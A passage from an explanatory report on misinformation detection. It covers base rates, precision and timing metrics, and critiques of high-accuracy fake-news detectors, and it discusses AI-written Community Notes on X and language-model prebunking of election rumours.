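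where $p_b$ is the probability on the benchmark and $p$ the corrected one. A benchmark probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. With a base rate of 1%, the odds become 9 to 99, and the corrected probability is 0.083. A story needs a benchmark probability of 0.99 to have an even chance of being fake.

The correction assumes that the platform's fake and true stories otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. The tests on later dates and new events give little reason to expect this. Calibration alone is not enough either. A program that gave every story a 1% chance of being fake would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which stories to check.

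### Scoring the top of the list

Human checkers can look at only a small part of the stream, so they depend on which stories a detector ranks highest. *Precision at $k$* is the share of fakes among the top $k$ stories. Suppose a platform has 10,000 fakes, and 500 of them are in a detector's top 1,000. Precision at 1,000 is then 50%, even though the list includes only 5% of the fakes. Another detector could have the same AUC but put only 100 fakes in its top 1,000, because AUC averages over the whole ranking.

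With one correct alarm in twelve, the detector still saves a checker work, because finding a fake takes about 12 flagged stories, compared with about 100 picked at random.

The stories most likely to be false aren't always the ones most worth checking. Of the 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that Full Fact examined, 46 had substantive potential to cause specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none. It therefore makes sense to consider how harmful a story would be if false, and how many people are likely to see it, when deciding which stories to check first.

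### How much harm a warning can still prevent

The simplest measure of *harm averted* is the share of a story's views that a warning could still prevent. If $V(t)$ is the number of views by the time $t$ of the warning, $V$ is the number the story would eventually have had without one, and $e$ is the fraction of later views that the warning prevents, then

$$\text{harm averted} = e\left(1 - \frac{V(t)}{V}\right)$$

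In the invented cascade that took off when a celebrity shared it, 90% of the reposts came after the fifth hour and 10% after the first day. If views followed the same pattern, even a perfect warning after a day could prevent at most a tenth of them.

Community Notes on X have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Slaughter and colleagues that found a 46% drop in reposts once a note is attached. Together, these figures suggest that a typical note prevents about 9% of a post's total reposts, and that the same note would prevent about 37% if it appeared after 20% of the engagement. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies, but it shows how much a warning's value depends on its timing.

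A score for a whole system would add up the views of fake stories that the system prevented, weighting more harmful stories more heavily, and subtract the views that true stories lost to false alarms. Like any measure based on stories that have finished spreading, a system can't use this score to decide when to act.

### Labels, reduced reach and queues

How many false alarms a platform can accept depends on what it does with a flagged story. If a correct alarm does good $B$ and a false one does harm $C$, the alarms do more good than harm only if the share that are correct is above $C/(B+C)$. The harm values in the table are invented, and the last column assumes a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%.

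| Action | Harm of a false alarm, compared with the good of a correct one | Share of alarms that must be right | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic "false" label | 9 times as large | 90% | 0.10% |
| Reduced reach | Equal | 50% | 0.91% |
| Queue for human checkers | One-eleventh | 8.3% | 10% |

An automatic label needs the highest precision because it publicly accuses someone of spreading a falsehood. A warning can do damage even before it is final. Columbia Journalism Review describes how a mistaken Community Note on a video of the October 2025 No Kings protest led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. Screenshots of the note spread before users had finished rating it.

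Reducing a story's reach does less damage to the person who posted it, and the platform can reverse the decision. But if the platform slows a true report of an attack for the first hour, the report may lose most of its readers. The error is also harder to spot, because the author and readers may not know it was slowed.

Many more false alarms are acceptable in a queue, since each one takes only a checker's time. But at five minutes per story, checking all 108,000 flagged stories would take 9,000 hours. Checking only the top 1,000 would take 83 hours but miss the fakes ranked lower. Waiting for a human check also reduces the time gained by early detection.

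### Xiao and Mayer's critique

Xiao and Mayer reviewed 248 well-cited papers from 2009 to 2024 and found that fewer than 10% tested a detector on current data and fewer than 5% tested one in real time. The few that did reported steep drops in performance. Two of them tested detectors for unreliable websites, and one likely reason for the drop is that most websites contain no news.

Xiao and Mayer's main objection is that most detectors don't check facts. They rely on stand-ins for falsehood, such as emotional wording or a suspicious account, which are easy to avoid. To show this, Xiao and Mayer repeated a 2021 experiment by Nasir and colleagues, whose network labels news articles as real or fake. The network was 99.5% accurate on ISOT, a dataset of 45,000 articles in which every true article comes from the news agency Reuters.

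They then ran the network on 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times, all of them true. It got 73% and 67% right. When they made half of each set false by changing names, numbers and verbs but not the style, the network's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

The last test is harsh because a human reader with only the article couldn't spot a changed figure either, as with the number of gunmen in Munich. The result shows that the network doesn't verify facts, but many real fakes differ from real news in more than one number. Some researchers say that false articles have recognisable "fingerprints", including emotional language and a narrower vocabulary. If so, a detector could help to rank stories even if it couldn't verify them. The fingerprints would still have to be detectable after a language model had rewritten the article, and such rewriting made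 several detectors less accurate in the tests on style.

The critique also applies less directly to some of the detectors covered here. Xiao and Mayer reran detectors for articles, troll accounts and websites, but none that follows a single story's early spread. They argue that methods based on a story's virality can't work early, which is fair for features such as depth and final size. Liu and Wu's path classifier avoids that objection by using the profiles of the first sharers, though it has the other problems already described. Xiao and Mayer's review leaves most systems based on large language models to future work.

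It recommends studying how software and people can work together. For example, a program could find urgent cases for human moderators or look for copies of posts that people have already flagged.

### A detector with 98% accuracy

New results still come in the form that Xiao and Mayer criticise. *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高* (刘, 2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily in October 2026, reports that a detector was more than 98% accurate on two datasets. A team at the Koneru Lakshmaiah Education Foundation in India developed the detector and described it in the International Journal of Information and Computer Security.

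The detector combines a transformer, a network built from attention layers, with "deer hunting optimisation". This search method, loosely modelled on hunters pursuing deer, chooses the network's settings automatically. Before the network reads an article, the program removes web addresses and punctuation. That may speed up the analysis, but it also removes one of the best early clues in the Crabtree story, the web address.

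The newspaper says the result means that the detector misses only one or two fakes in every 100 news items. But accuracy also counts true stories wrongly flagged, and these are the main problem when fakes are rare. If the detector were right about 98% of the stories of each kind, it would flag 9,800 of the 10,000 fakes in the million-story example, but also 19,800 true stories, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

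The team plans to test the detector next on real social media posts, including deceptive ones that closely resemble legitimate reports. For now it works only on text. The newspaper doesn't name the datasets, so readers can't tell whether they contain a shortcut like the one in ISOT.

Earlier work reported similar accuracy. Keele University's *AI-powered tool developed by Keele scientists can detect fake news* reports 99% accuracy for a system that combines the votes of several classifiers. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 98% accurate classifier for COVID-19 misinformation, which also generates counter-messages. Its developers used existing datasets and didn't test whether the messages changed people's behavior.

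### What platforms and fact-checkers use

Very few published tests run an early detector forward on a live stream. Xiao and Mayer note that moderation still depends heavily on user reports and human decisions, and that commercial fact-checking services generally keep their code and training data private. Some fact-checkers build their own tools. In *Fighting fake news with AI*, Ismail (2026) visits a team in Abuja, Nigeria, that develops software to help west African media and the public judge whether information is true.

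X is unusual in publishing detailed data. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe how the system chooses posts for AI programs that write notes. Posts enter the largest feed after a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true, and move into smaller feeds as more people ask for a note. The largest feed has 57 times as many posts as the smallest. The smallest has the highest proportion of posts that eventually get a helpful note, but posts take the longest to reach it. A note writer therefore has to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for a more selective feed.

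The largest AI writer, called the Community Writer, uses a small neural network to decide which posts to work on first. The network uses many of the signals discussed in earlier sections:

- the text, language and age of the post
- its views, likes, replies and reposts, both as totals and relative to its age and views
- the author's followers, posting history and record of earlier notes

The program saves these values each time a post appears in a feed, so the network trains on what was known at that moment. This avoids the leakage that profiles downloaded years later can cause. If the writer tries a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when more replies and requests may be available.

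The network predicts whether a post will get a helpful note, not whether it is false. A false post that few people see will probably never get the ten or so ratings that a note needs, so the network learns to skip it. Skipping such posts is a sensible use of raters' time, but it means the network's results can't be used to measure what share of all false posts the system finds.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of all helpful notes while using 22% of the ratings. On 60% of the posts it covered alongside other writers, it was the first to propose a note that it didn't later delete. Those notes may still have come late, because the other writers may have been slow too. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people, so each group covers posts that the other misses.

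AI writers quickly became important to Community Notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that they wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18.0% of their notes were rated helpful, more than double the human rate. Indicator reports that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

### A forward test of AI-written notes

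Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI program to write notes on X posts from November 2025 to January 2026. Because real users rated the notes as they appeared, the test avoids many of the problems of old datasets. The program searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

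| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Individual raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones. Among politically neutral raters the advantage was about ten percentage points, and it shrank towards both political extremes, faster on the right. But fewer of the AI notes reached helpful status, mainly because they arrived later and so received fewer ratings. On posts with both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes were written before the AI ones. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

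This test measured note writing and provides little evidence about early detection, because the program could see a post only after enough users had flagged it as possibly misleading. Its advantage was also smallest, and possibly zero, on posts about AI-generated content.

Delay affects human notes in the same way. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* found that the later someone writes a note, the less likely it is to be rated helpful and the longer that rating takes. Fortune (2025) reports that the average time for a note to go live fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. The median is about 15 hours. According to research cited in *Needs More Ratings*, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that the system struggles most during disasters and political violence, when false claims can spread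 faster than notes appear.

### Countering election rumours in advance

Researchers at Caltech and Washington University in St. Louis have used AI for a different purpose, called *prebunking*. Readers see a weakened version of a false claim together with the facts, in the hope that they will be less likely to believe the full version when they encounter it later. Writing a new article for every rumour used to take an expert's time, so Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, had a language model do it.

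The researchers first refined a set of instructions by hand until the model's article on one rumour needed no more editing. The model then used the same instructions, along with official information on election security, to write articles about five rumours. The rumours concerned voter fraud, voter rolls, hacking, voting machines and the "blue shift", the late movement of vote counts towards the Democrats.

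In an experiment before the 2024 US election, 4,293 registered voters each read either a prebunking article or an unrelated one about remote work, then a persuasive article promoting the rumour. The researchers adapted the persuasive articles from ones published by Breitbart (Savat, 2026, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*).

| Average belief in the rumour, from 0 to 10 | Before | After |
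|---|---|---|
| Read the unrelated article | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| Read the prebunking article | 4.85 | 4.78 |

The prebunking article lowered belief by about half a point compared with the unrelated one. Part of this effect remained a week later. Articles written entirely by the model worked about as well as those a person had reviewed, and the results were similar for supporters of different parties.

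The effect on trust in elections was weaker. Confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately was 0.19 points higher after prebunking, but in the 2024 version of the paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant a week later. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, which describes the version published in Royal Society Open Science in 2026, reports that the protective effect on election confidence was still measurable after a week.

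Someone gives this system a rumour already known to be false and reliable facts with which to answer it, so unlike a detector, it never has to decide whether a story is true. That suits claims about voting machines, which return at every election. It would have been much less useful against the Crabtree story in its first minutes, before anyone had identified it as a fake. The experiment also ensured that people read the prebunking article just before the rumour, whereas an election office would have to reach voters first. Caltech reports that the team hopes to work with election officials and has released a public demonstration of the tool.
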